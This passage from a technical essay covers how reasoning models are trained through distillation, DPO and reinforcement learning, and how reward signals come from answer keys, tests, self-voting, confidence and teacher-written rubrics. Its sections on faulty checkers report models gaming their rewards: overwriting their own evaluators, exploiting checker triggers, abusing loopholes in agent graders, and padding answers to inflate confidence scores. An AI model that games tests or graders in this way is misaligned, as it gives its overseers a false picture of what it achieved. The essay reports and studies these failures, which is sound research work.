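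The AIME figures are also noisy because Xu and colleagues averaged only three runs on 30 problems. Liu and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 1.8 points for an average of 16 runs. If Phi's scores vary as much from run to run, the standard deviation of a three-run average would be about 4 points, so chance could account for much of the 7.5-point gain from RL.

Pass@k on AIME 2024 was also much higher after imitation and DPO than for the original model, and RL then added about 7 points on average. Xu and colleagues conclude that distillation extended the student's reasoning boundary and gave RL a strong foundation. The model they plotted had also been trained with DPO, so the curves don't show the effect of imitation alone.

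Even after this preparation, success on hard questions was rare. For some, Xu and colleagues had to draw 128 rollouts to get one correct response. In such a group, GRPO gives the one success an advantage of √127, or about 11.3, and each failure an advantage of about −0.09, so a single response dominates the update. They kept every success and an equal number of failures, which makes the advantages +1 and −1. They also dropped questions whose correct responses varied greatly in length, and lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 over the first half of training. An existing variant of GRPO without these changes made the student steadily worse.

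### Olmo 3 and the stage in between

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also put DPO between imitation and RL when training its open reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think. The *Olmo 3* paper (2025) documents the recipe in unusual detail, and Ai2 released the training datasets. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, written by members of the project, the recipe distills from various leading open and closed models. The *Olmo 3* paper reports gains at all three stages, and a larger gain from RL after DPO than directly after imitation.

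DPO may help because it can still use teacher outputs that are no longer worth imitating. *Dolci*, an unsigned third-party summary of the Olmo 3 datasets, reports that imitating Qwen3-32B's responses lowered performance. Performance rose substantially when the same kind of responses were paired with worse ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B and used for DPO. DPO mostly trains the student on the differences between the better response and the worse one, rather than on everything in the better one.

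A training stage can prepare a model for RL without raising every score. According to FriendliAI's copy of the model card, the 7B version scored 94.4% on the MATH benchmark after imitation, 92.4% after DPO and 95.1% after RL. These differences are small and come from one benchmark, but a developer who looked only at that score would have skipped DPO.

Ai2 also filtered the RL questions, discarding those the model already answered correctly too often to learn from (*The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, 2026). After the first release, Ai2 continued the 32B model's RL run for another 21 days and reported substantial further gains, so the starting model could support more improvement than the original run had produced.

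### When more imitation stops helping or does harm

For some models, better imitation does not improve the final result. When Kang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B more examples to imitate, its score before RL rose substantially, but its score after RL stayed about the same. Repeated passes over the same data lowered the final score. Javaheri and colleagues' small Qwen2.5 students also gained little from imitating before RL. One plausible reason is that Qwen models already have the habits that imitation would teach, as Gandhi and colleagues found for the 3B version.

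Training a model on too few imitation examples can also make it worse than it was before. Before developing their full recipe, Xu and colleagues trained Phi-4-Mini on LIMO and S1K, two small, curated sets of reasoning examples that had worked well for larger models. Its MATH-500 score fell from 71.8% to 57.8% with LIMO and to 47.0% with S1K. A small set of long traces may disrupt a small model's usual way of answering without giving it a reliable new one.

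Human experts' solutions can cause similar trouble, even though they show how to solve problems that the student model never solves itself. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) argues that these solutions skip steps that a human reader can fill in but a model can't. A model that imitates them directly learns to skip steps too, and its reasoning gets worse.

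The remedy is to have the model rewrite each expert solution in its own style. For reasoning models, the student proposes one token at a time, and a frozen copy of the same model, which is given the expert's solution, accepts or replaces each token. The result follows the expert's argument but fills in the missing steps. Because the copy has the expert's solution, however, it sometimes jumps to a result without justifying it. To discourage this, training also makes the student less likely to produce what the model would write if given only the key intermediate results.

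Mendes and colleagues tested a simpler version of the rewriting on 417 AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts each. Their method raised pass@k on harder benchmarks, whereas GRPO on the same problems lowered it. Across all their experiments, fewer than 1,000 expert solutions produced pass@128 gains of up to 31%. If pass@k at large *k* predicts the outcome of RL as well as Kang and colleagues found, this kind of imitation, which involves no stronger model, should make a good starting point.

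### Doing the stages in sequence or together

All of these recipes finish imitating before RL starts. The alternative is to keep the teacher involved during RL. One existing method, KDRL, replaces the reference model in GRPO's KL penalty with the teacher, which changes the distribution that training aims for:

$$p^*(y)\;\propto\;p_T(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The optimum is now a reweighted version of the teacher instead of the student, so a permanent pull towards the teacher helps where the teacher is better and holds the student back where it isn't. Suppose β is 0.5, the teacher solves a question 60% of the time, and the student solves it 0.1% of the time. The optimal success rate is about 0.7% with ordinary RL and about 92% with this method. But if the teacher solves a question 1% of the time and the student 5%, the optimal rate is 28% with ordinary RL and only 7% with this method.

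Zhang and colleagues designed a method that follows the teacher more selectively. GRPO's clipping measures each change in a token's probability from the student's old value. They measure it from a blend of that value and the teacher's probability:

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})^{\alpha}\;p_T(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})^{1-\alpha}}$$

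In the earlier clipping example, a token in a successful rollout started at a probability of 0.30, and GRPO stopped rewarding increases above a limit of 0.36. With α = 0.5, the limit rises to about 0.51 if the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.6. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the limit falls to about 0.21, which is below the student's 0.30, so the update doesn't raise the token's probability. The reward still determines whether a token should become more or less likely, and the teacher affects how far the change can go.

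On long mathematics problems, this method beat GRPO by an average of 2.5 points for a 1.7B base model and 5.5 points for an 8B one. It also beat the fixed pull towards the teacher. The fixed pull raised pass@32 relatively more than pass@1, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that it worked mainly through imitation.

Both methods need the teacher's probability for every token the student writes, which an outsider usually can't get from a closed model. Some other ways of combining imitation and RL need only the teacher's text. A developer can alternate between the two, as DeepSeek did for R1, or add a teacher's correct response to a group in which every rollout failed. The added response gives the responses in that group nonzero advantages, although the student may have trouble learning from text so unlike its own.

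Kang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that running the stages in sequence was still the industry standard and that the mixed methods had unsolved problems with stability and data. Separate stages also let a developer train several imitating models, compare their pass@64, and run RL only on the most promising one.

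## Reward signals that need no teacher

A student that sometimes succeeds can improve through RL only if the developer can tell its successes from its failures. In much of mathematics and programming, a short program can do this without the teacher's help. Researchers have also tried scoring rollouts without an outside check, based on how well the student's answers agree with each other or how confident it is.

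### Answer keys and their mistakes

A program checks the student's final answer by finding it in the response, converting it to a standard form and testing whether it equals the answer key. A program that only compares characters would reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", so better versions allow for rounding or use algebra software.

Even the better checkers reject many correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty rewards. In mathematics, rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but on average they recognized only 86% to 93% of correct ones. On general science questions, they recognized only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

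The effect on training depends on two error rates. Let e₊ be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong response, and e₋ the chance that it rejects a correct one. Correct responses then earn 1 − e₋ on average, and wrong ones earn e₊. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the training signal depends on the difference:

$$J=1-e_--e_+$$

A perfect checker has a J of 1. At a J of 0, the reward carries no information about correctness, and below 0, training favors wrong answers. One checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones had a J of about 0.9, which should slow training only a little.

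Some students tolerate far more random error than that. Lv and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which gave an average J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

Errors that a student can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in a checker for arithmetic tasks. When the checker also accepted any response containing the word "python", the student's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. But when a trigger worked only half the time, the student did not learn to exploit it. A checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to the harm it will do, because a response that it wrongly accepts may be rare at first but appear in nearly every rollout once the student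 learns to produce it.

### Unit tests, proof checkers and environments

Unit tests require inputs with known correct behavior and an isolated place to run the student's code. Their usual error is accepting wrong programs, since a bug goes unnoticed if no test covers it. Gupta and Joshi report that on 28.5% of the tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Asking a language model to write better tests didn't solve the problem, because 61.9% of its tests rejected the correct patch.

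Weak tests don't always spoil training. In one experiment on short Python exercises, they inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly affected accuracy on held-out problems. Letting the student edit the tests is much worse. A Phi-4-mini model that could overwrite its own evaluator ended up cheating in 99.9% of rollouts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

Imitation can pass on cheating. Khalifa and colleagues trained six models on reasoning traces, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of RL, and their real performance collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models also learned to cheat, but their performance stopped improving rather than collapsing. Few models were tested, but the results suggest that developers should filter a teacher's outputs for cheating before imitation, even though filtering them for correctness seems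 to matter little.

A proof checker can grade a student's work without an answer key. The student writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program verifies every step. The check is extremely reliable, but somebody first has to translate the problem into Lean, and the translation can be wrong. For example, a theorem that starts "let x be a real number whose square is −1" is provable whatever it concludes, because no such number exists. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five Lean benchmarks and reported 4,833 issues, including statements with impossible assumptions like this one and statements that can't be proved. They confirmed 398 of the issues by formal proof.

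For agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, the developer needs a simulated environment, such as a copy of a shop's order system that software can reset before each rollout. If the task is to refund one order, a script can then check that the refund exists, the amount is right, and no other order has changed. Without the last check, an agent that refunded every order would pass.

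Across 13 frontier models, agents exploited such loopholes in script-based graders at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Tightening the graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. These figures come from tests of finished models, and Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how such grader errors affect agents during training.

### Why good tasks are scarce

The scoring rule is often only a few lines of code, and most of the work goes into the tasks, which stop being useful as the student improves. If the success rate is *p*, the chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains both successes and failures, as GRPO needs, is

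$$1-p^{16}-(1-p)^{16}$$

A student that learns by comparing 16 attempts at the same task needs both successes and failures among them. The chance of getting both is almost 100% when the student succeeds half the time, 81% when it succeeds nine times in ten, and 15% when it succeeds 99 times in 100. A student that learns quickly therefore runs out of useful tasks, and repeating old ones encourages memorization.

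The tasks also need correct answers. Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers in an answer key with wrong answers that the model tended to give. The more they replaced, the worse the student did. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking the answers was the only remedy that worked. The same researchers found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query tasks.

Software can generate endless arithmetic problems, but practising arithmetic probably won't teach a model to repair a payment system. A realistic environment for learning such repairs needs working software, believable data and a grader that someone has tested by trying to cheat it. American firms such as Mechanize supply environments to AI developers. CNAS argues that China's weaker market for environments and expert-written data suggests Chinese developers rely on distillation instead. The weaker market is weak evidence by itself,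 since a large developer could build environments in-house.

### Agreement among the student's own answers

When the correct answer is unknown, a majority vote among the student's own answers can stand in for it. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct. Each rollout earned a reward of 1 if it matched that answer and 0 otherwise, and GRPO trained the model on these rewards. The method requires questions whose answers are short enough to compare.

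Suppose two students each make ten attempts at √(3 − √(3 + x)) = x, where the correct answer is 1. In the table, one student is right 60% of the time, and the other is right 30% of the time but makes one particular mistake more often. The last column gives each answer's share at the ideal endpoint of RL with a β of 0.5 and plain rewards, as calculated earlier for answer keys.

| Student | Answer | Attempts | Reward | GRPO advantage | Ideal share after RL |
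|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% correct | 1 (correct) | 6 | 1 | +0.82 | 92% |
| | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1.22 | 4% |
| | 3.3 | 2 | 0 | −1.22 | 4% |
| 30% correct | 1 (correct) | 3 | 0 | −0.82 | 8% |
| | 0 | 4 | 1 | +1.22 | 83% |
| | three other answers | 3 in total | 0 | −0.82 | 8% |

For the first student, the vote gives exactly the same rewards as an answer key would. For the second, J is about −0.57, and training reinforces the mistake, so the next vote will be even more lopsided. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes this cycle. Low accuracy alone wouldn't cause it, because if the second student's wrong answers were all different, the correct answer, 1, would win the vote with only three attempts out of ten.

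Real votes follow a similar pattern. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes 64 answers from a small Qwen model to each MATH-500 problem. Very frequent answers were mostly right, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between could be either.

Zuo and colleagues trained models on the benchmark questions themselves, without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. The 8B Llama student that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024, so a student of a strong teacher can apparently improve a good deal without the teacher or an answer key. But self-voting lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on GPQA by 1.4 points.

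Voting worked on AIME even though only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers were correct at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain that 92% of the rewards were still correct, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong majority answer and so correctly received a reward of 0. But accurate rewards aren't necessarily useful. The model was wrong about 87% of the time, so giving every rollout a reward of 0 would have been about 87% accurate and taught the model nothing. A more likely reason for the gains is that training on the questions with correct majority answers improved the model's work on the others.

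Voting also becomes less reliable with long training. According to Gupta and Joshi, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that every self-generated reward it tested on a large training set eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run with majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the problem.

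Even a small amount of outside checking helps a lot. One method counted the student's majority answer only if a Lean proof supported it, and it did almost as well as with a full answer key. In another, human labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose the problems carefully instead of at random.

### The student's own confidence

Intuitor, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, needs only questions. It scores each response by how sure the student was of its tokens while writing it, a quantity called self-certainty:

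$$u(y)=\frac1{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

*U* is the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. If the student is completely uncertain about the next token, its distribution is also uniform and the divergence is zero. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give a divergence of 0.43, and 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08. GRPO then favors the responses in a group with the highest average divergence.

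Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with three rewards. The table gives percentage scores on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks. In CRUXEval, the model must predict what a short program will output.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
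| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training on the model's own confidence worked almost as well as training with an answer key in mathematics, and better in programming, which the model hadn't practiced. Part of the improvement may come from more coherent output. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 0.2% on GSM8K because it wrote repetitive nonsense in the chat format. Training on self-certainty alone raised its score to 71.1%, so it must already have known a good deal of arithmetic.

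If a student is confidently wrong, rewarding its confidence makes the error more common. The student can also learn to raise its score without answering better. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model to measure confidence, the student learned by about step 100 to append another, already solved problem to its answer. Its responses grew much longer and its accuracy collapsed. Measuring confidence with the current student avoided this in their run, but Gupta and Joshi cite longer runs that collapsed anyway.

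### When the reward is random

Shortly after these methods appeared, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how bad a reward could be and still appear to work. They used five rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | the correct answer | 29.1 |
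| Majority vote | the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | a most common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus appeared to produce almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The effect depended heavily on the model, and also on the test. Spurious rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

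One explanation is based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python programs and make up their output. Javaheri and colleagues had already seen ordinary RL reinforce this tendency. Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained code, and 61% of those were right, compared with 28% of the rest. During training, the share of answers with code rose to at least 90% under every spurious reward.

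Shao and colleagues now attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping in GRPO. Without clipping, random rewards should reinforce nothing, since they favor and penalize every habit equally. With a clipping width of 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.90 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach, so clipping never stops upward updates. It does stop downward updates, at 0.72. A token that starts at 0.10 can reach both of its limits, 0.12 and 0.08. Random rewards can therefore make common tokens more common. When the researchers removed clipping, the steady gain disappeared, and performance in individual runs rose or fell by chance.

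Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute Qwen's gains from random rewards to leaked test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's rate was zero. When they trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly made it worse.

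The leak is hard to dispute, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't prove that it caused the gains. Long calculations are a different kind of problem from those in MATH-500, as well as being new, and writing imaginary Python may not help with them. The two explanations are also compatible, since clipping could strengthen whatever the model does most readily, including recalling a memorized solution. The cause remains unsettled. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It argues that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal, reports gains in models outside the Qwen family, and attributes the effect to the strength of the starting model.

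### What a claimed gain has to beat

In all of these explanations, the model already had the ability before RL began, so a gain during RL isn't necessarily something RL taught. If a student first imitated a teacher, the ability could have come from pre-training or from the teacher.

Sometimes a different prompt brings out such ability without training. Starting Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its MATH-500 score from 49.4% to 64.4%. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues also report a meaningless prompt that added 19.4 points over the default one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with RL should at least beat the original model when given good worked examples in its prompt, since these can be added without training.

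Inconsistent baselines are a serious problem in this literature. Before any RL, Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.8% on MATH-500 in Lv and colleagues' tests, 34.5% in Yue and colleagues', 41.6% in Shao and colleagues' and 60.5% in Zuo and colleagues'. After RL with correct or majority-vote rewards, the Lv, Yue and Zuo teams reported scores between 76% and 81%. Their reported gains therefore range from 20 to 71 points, mostly because they prompted and tested the model differently before RL.

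Evidence for a new reward is convincing when a study compares it with a random one, tests several model families, and includes questions written after the models' training data ended. By that standard, the large Qwen gains from self-voting deserve suspicion. The Llama gains are better evidence, but they also need to be replicated, because Shao and colleagues tried self-voting on other families and, with few exceptions, found no improvement. The problem is widespread, since 44 of the 46 model-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used Qwen.

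### Work without a cheap check

None of these signals works well for tasks whose results are long, varied or slow to judge. The nearest substitute for a checker uses the student's own probabilities. The student writes its reasoning, and software then computes how likely the student would be to continue with a reference answer *y\**:

$$r=p_\theta(y^*\mid x,\ \text{reasoning})$$

The reward for a line of reasoning is the probability of the reference answer after it, which might be 0.6 for one line and 0.1 for another. When there is only one correct answer, this gives the same result on average as checking for an exact match. Gupta and Joshi report that a variant called RLPR, which averages over the answer's tokens, ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time on general questions, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker. But this kind of reward still gives too little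 credit to a correct answer worded differently from the reference. A long report can be good in many different ways, so closeness to one reference is a very poor measure of its quality.

Voting fails on long writing for a similar reason, because no two essays are the same and so there are no matching answers to count. The model's confidence can be measured for any text, but using it as a reward would probably favor predictable prose. In open-ended research, nobody may know for months whether a result holds up, and experts can disagree about whether the question was worth asking.

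Tests can check part of a large software change. CNAS gives the example of converting an entire codebase to another programming language while preserving every feature. The new program should produce the same output as the old one from the same input, so tests can compare the two. This comparison covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, and it doesn't show whether people will be able to maintain the new code. The feedback is also sparse. If each rollout took 10 million tokens, a group of 16 would produce 160 million tokens and only 16 scores. A developer needs people or a judge model to review whatever the tests leave out.

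## Reward signals drawn from the teacher's visible outputs

Even a teacher that hides its reasoning can help judge work that no program can check. Its final answers can serve as an answer key, it can grade the student's attempts, and another model can learn to tell the teacher's writing from the student's. The student writes its own reasoning in all of these methods, so the teacher's hidden reasoning is less of an obstacle than in imitation. But a reward based on the teacher may again limit the student to the teacher's level, a limit that RL with an outside check avoids.

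### The teacher's answers as an answer key

A developer can collect the teacher's final answer to each question and reward the student for matching it. This works like any other answer key when the teacher is right, but a student that answers correctly misses the reward when the teacher is wrong.

Of the sixteen rollouts on √(3 − √(3 + x)) = x, five ended in the correct answer of 1, six in 0, and five in about 3.3. If the teacher's answer is 0, GRPO gives the six rollouts that made the same mistake an advantage of +1.29 each, and the other ten, including the five correct ones, −0.77 each. If the teacher's answer is 7, no rollout matches it and the question contributes nothing.

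A wrong key therefore does harm mainly when the student makes the same mistake. That is more likely if the student has already imitated this teacher, because imitation copies the teacher's errors too. Using the same teacher for imitation and for the answer key may be riskier than its error rate suggests. The developer can ask the teacher each question several times and drop questions where its answers differ, but this won't catch a mistake the teacher makes every time.

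A student that perfectly matched an answer key made from the teacher's answers would be as accurate as the teacher on the training questions. It could still do better than the teacher on other questions, because practice on the questions the teacher answered correctly improves reasoning that it uses elsewhere.

Many answers in science, law or business can be worded in several ways, so a developer also needs a way to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. The General Reasoner project trained a small checker for this, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on data from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini's judgments thus shaped the reward, but the developer could run the checker locally. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same checker as its main point of comparison.

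### How likely the student finds the answer

Zhou and colleagues' own method, VeriFree, needs no checker. It rewards the student's reasoning *z* by the probability that the student then gives to the reference answer *y\**. Leaving out the baseline that they subtract to reduce noise, the update is

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;p_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\left[\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(z\mid x)}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

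The first term in the brackets makes the reasoning more likely, and the second makes the reference answer more likely after that reasoning. The update is less random than one based on an exact-match check, because reasoning that leads to the right answer 60% of the time always gets a reward of 0.6, whereas a check would give it 1 on some attempts and 0 on others.

The weight in front of the brackets also limits how strongly VeriFree trains the student to give an answer that its reasoning doesn't support. Some older methods gave the reference answer the same weight whatever the reasoning. If a student reasoned its way to seven apples and the reference answer was six, these methods would still train it to write "six" next. VeriFree does so only weakly, because the student gives "six" a low probability after arguing for seven.

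*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) scores a reference answer of several tokens by the mean of the token probabilities instead of their product, because a single unlikely word can greatly change the product. If the probabilities are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. The method then subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Within a GRPO group, the subtraction alone would not change the advantages, since it is the same for every rollout. The clipping does change them, because all reasoning that made the answer less likely gets the same reward of zero.

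Zhou and colleagues tested VeriFree on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subject areas. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Student | Before RL | Checker trained on Gemini's data | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |

Yu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6% with their likelihood reward across seven general and mathematical benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, compared with 52.0% for General Reasoner and 49.4% for VeriFree. The base model averaged 40.9%, but Alibaba's instruction-tuned version averaged 49.0%, so much of the gain may be ordinary instruction following. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are more persuasive because that model was already instruction-tuned. Its average rose from 35.6% to 42.3% with the likelihood reward and to 38.5% with a rule-based checker.

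Both teams took their questions from a collection of web material, and neither tested how a closed teacher's mistakes affect the methods. In principle, both methods share the answer key's weakness: if the teacher's answer is wrong, training favors reasoning that leads towards it. VeriFree's second term also trains the student to state the wrong answer. A likelihood reward can do harm where an answer key would do none, because when no rollout ends in the teacher's wrong answer, the key gives every rollout a zero, but the probabilities of that answer still differ slightly between rollouts and so produce a signal. Both methods limit this problem. Yu and colleagues drop questions whose rewards barely vary, and VeriFree doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so tiny differences produce tiny updates.

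Long answers remain difficult. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose reference answer was shorter than seven tokens. Allowing for several equivalent correct answers improved their results slightly, which suggests that relying on one wording worsens results even for short mathematical answers.

### The teacher as judge

A judge model can score work that has no single correct answer. The developer can ask it for a score from 1 to 10, have it rank several rollouts, or give it a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) tested rubrics on medicine and science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics, usually with access to a reference answer. The smaller gpt-4o-mini then judged 16 rollouts per question from a Qwen2.5-7B student, which was trained on these judgments with GRPO.

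In one version, the judge marks each criterion *j* as met (c_j = 1) or not (c_j = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis during the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria with a total weight of 5.3. A response that recommended all 780 units at once, without mentioning partial correction or its purpose, would miss three criteria with a combined weight of 2.6. It would still score 2.7/5.3, or about 0.51, for good arithmetic and presentation.

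Fixed weights can give a dangerous answer half the available reward. The version that worked better overall has the judge read the whole rubric and give one score. The table shows how students did on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with grading criteria written by physicians.

| Training method | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge gives a score from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
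| Judge compares the response with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0 |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9 |
| Judge uses a human-written rubric | 34.8 |

Small differences here mean little, since what appears to be the same setup as the 35.9% row scored 37.2% in another comparison by Gunjal and colleagues. The gap between a bare score and a detailed rubric is much too large to dismiss that way, but it has another possible explanation. The researchers used gpt-4o-mini both to reward the student and to score the main HealthBench results, so a student that learned to tailor its answers to this judge would look better than it was. GPQA Diamond avoids this problem because its questions are multiple-choice. Rubrics also helped there, but by at most 7% relative to the bare score, compared with up to 31% on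 HealthBench.

Rubrics can be useful even when there is an answer key. A student that reasons nonsensically but guesses the right answer gets full reward under an answer key, but a rubric can penalize the bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites work in which combining the two kinds of reward did better than using either alone.

A teacher that acts as a judge limits the student less directly than one that supplies an answer key. Since checking is often easier than solving, a teacher may recognize a good argument that it would not have found. The student is then limited by what the teacher can recognize, which is a higher limit than what the teacher can write. This advantage shrinks when the judge relies on a reference that the teacher wrote. If the teacher thinks the answer is 0, its rubric will probably list 0 as an essential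 criterion. Gunjal and colleagues compared their student with other 7B models, not with the models that wrote its rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether a student can surpass its judge.

Judges are also easier to exploit than answer keys. Gunjal and colleagues point out that reward models trained on preferences tend to learn superficial features such as length and formatting. A student could then get a higher reward by adding a reassuring summary to every response.

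### Training a local judge

Querying a closed teacher about every rollout is slow and expensive, so a developer can instead collect a limited number of its judgments and train a local reward model to predict them. If the teacher prefers response y⁺ to y⁻, the usual loss for the reward model *R* is

$$\mathcal L_R=-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y^+)-R(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac1{1+e^{-u}}$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the preferred response scores two points higher. After this training, RL can run for as long as the developer likes without querying the teacher.

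Swamy and colleagues' work on summaries suggests that training a local reward model on the teacher's judgments may be worthwhile, because judging summaries well can be simpler to learn than writing them well. However, the reward model adds its own errors to the teacher's. These errors get worse as RL changes the student, because the reward model learned from the student's early responses and may not have been trained on anything like the later ones. Fresh judgments from the teacher would help, but the developer would have to keep paying for them.

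### The dispute over graders

In its February 2026 post, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had given Claude rubric-based grading tasks, which made Claude "function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". Lambert doubts that such grading matters much, arguing that graders in RL are messy and don't give a large improvement, and that Chinese laboratories could not afford to use the strongest models this way. Given the small volume reported, he thinks DeepSeek was probably initializing an internal model or running a small experiment.

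The numbers support his point about scale. Anthropic counted over 150,000 exchanges with DeepSeek and listed grading as only one of their three purposes. Gunjal and colleagues' medical training set has about 20,000 questions, so 16 rollouts per question would produce 320,000 responses to judge in a single pass. Judging each rubric criterion separately, at an average of 7.5 per question, would take about 2.4 million requests. However, DeepSeek could have had Claude grade several responses in one exchange, or trained a local reward model on Claude's judgments. Either method would let 150,000 exchanges support much more training.

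The evidence on whether graders help is more mixed. Gunjal and colleagues' student gained a lot from good grading on tasks that no program can check, but the grader didn't have to be an especially strong model. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a HealthBench score of 34.2%, and those that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the same way led to 31.9%. Giving o3-mini a reference answer raised the score obtained with its rubrics from 32.4% to 35.9%, a larger difference than the one between GPT-4o and the small Qwen model. A rubric also made smaller judges agree better with physicians' preferences, and it helped them more than it helped large ones.

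So Lambert is probably right that access to the best model adds little to grading, at least for a student of this size. His claim that graders themselves improve a student only a little is harder to accept for tasks such as medical advice, where Gunjal and colleagues' alternatives did considerably worse. Anthropic's report shows that DeepSeek used Claude for grading, but not how much this improved DeepSeek's models.

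### A discriminator that learns to recognize the teacher

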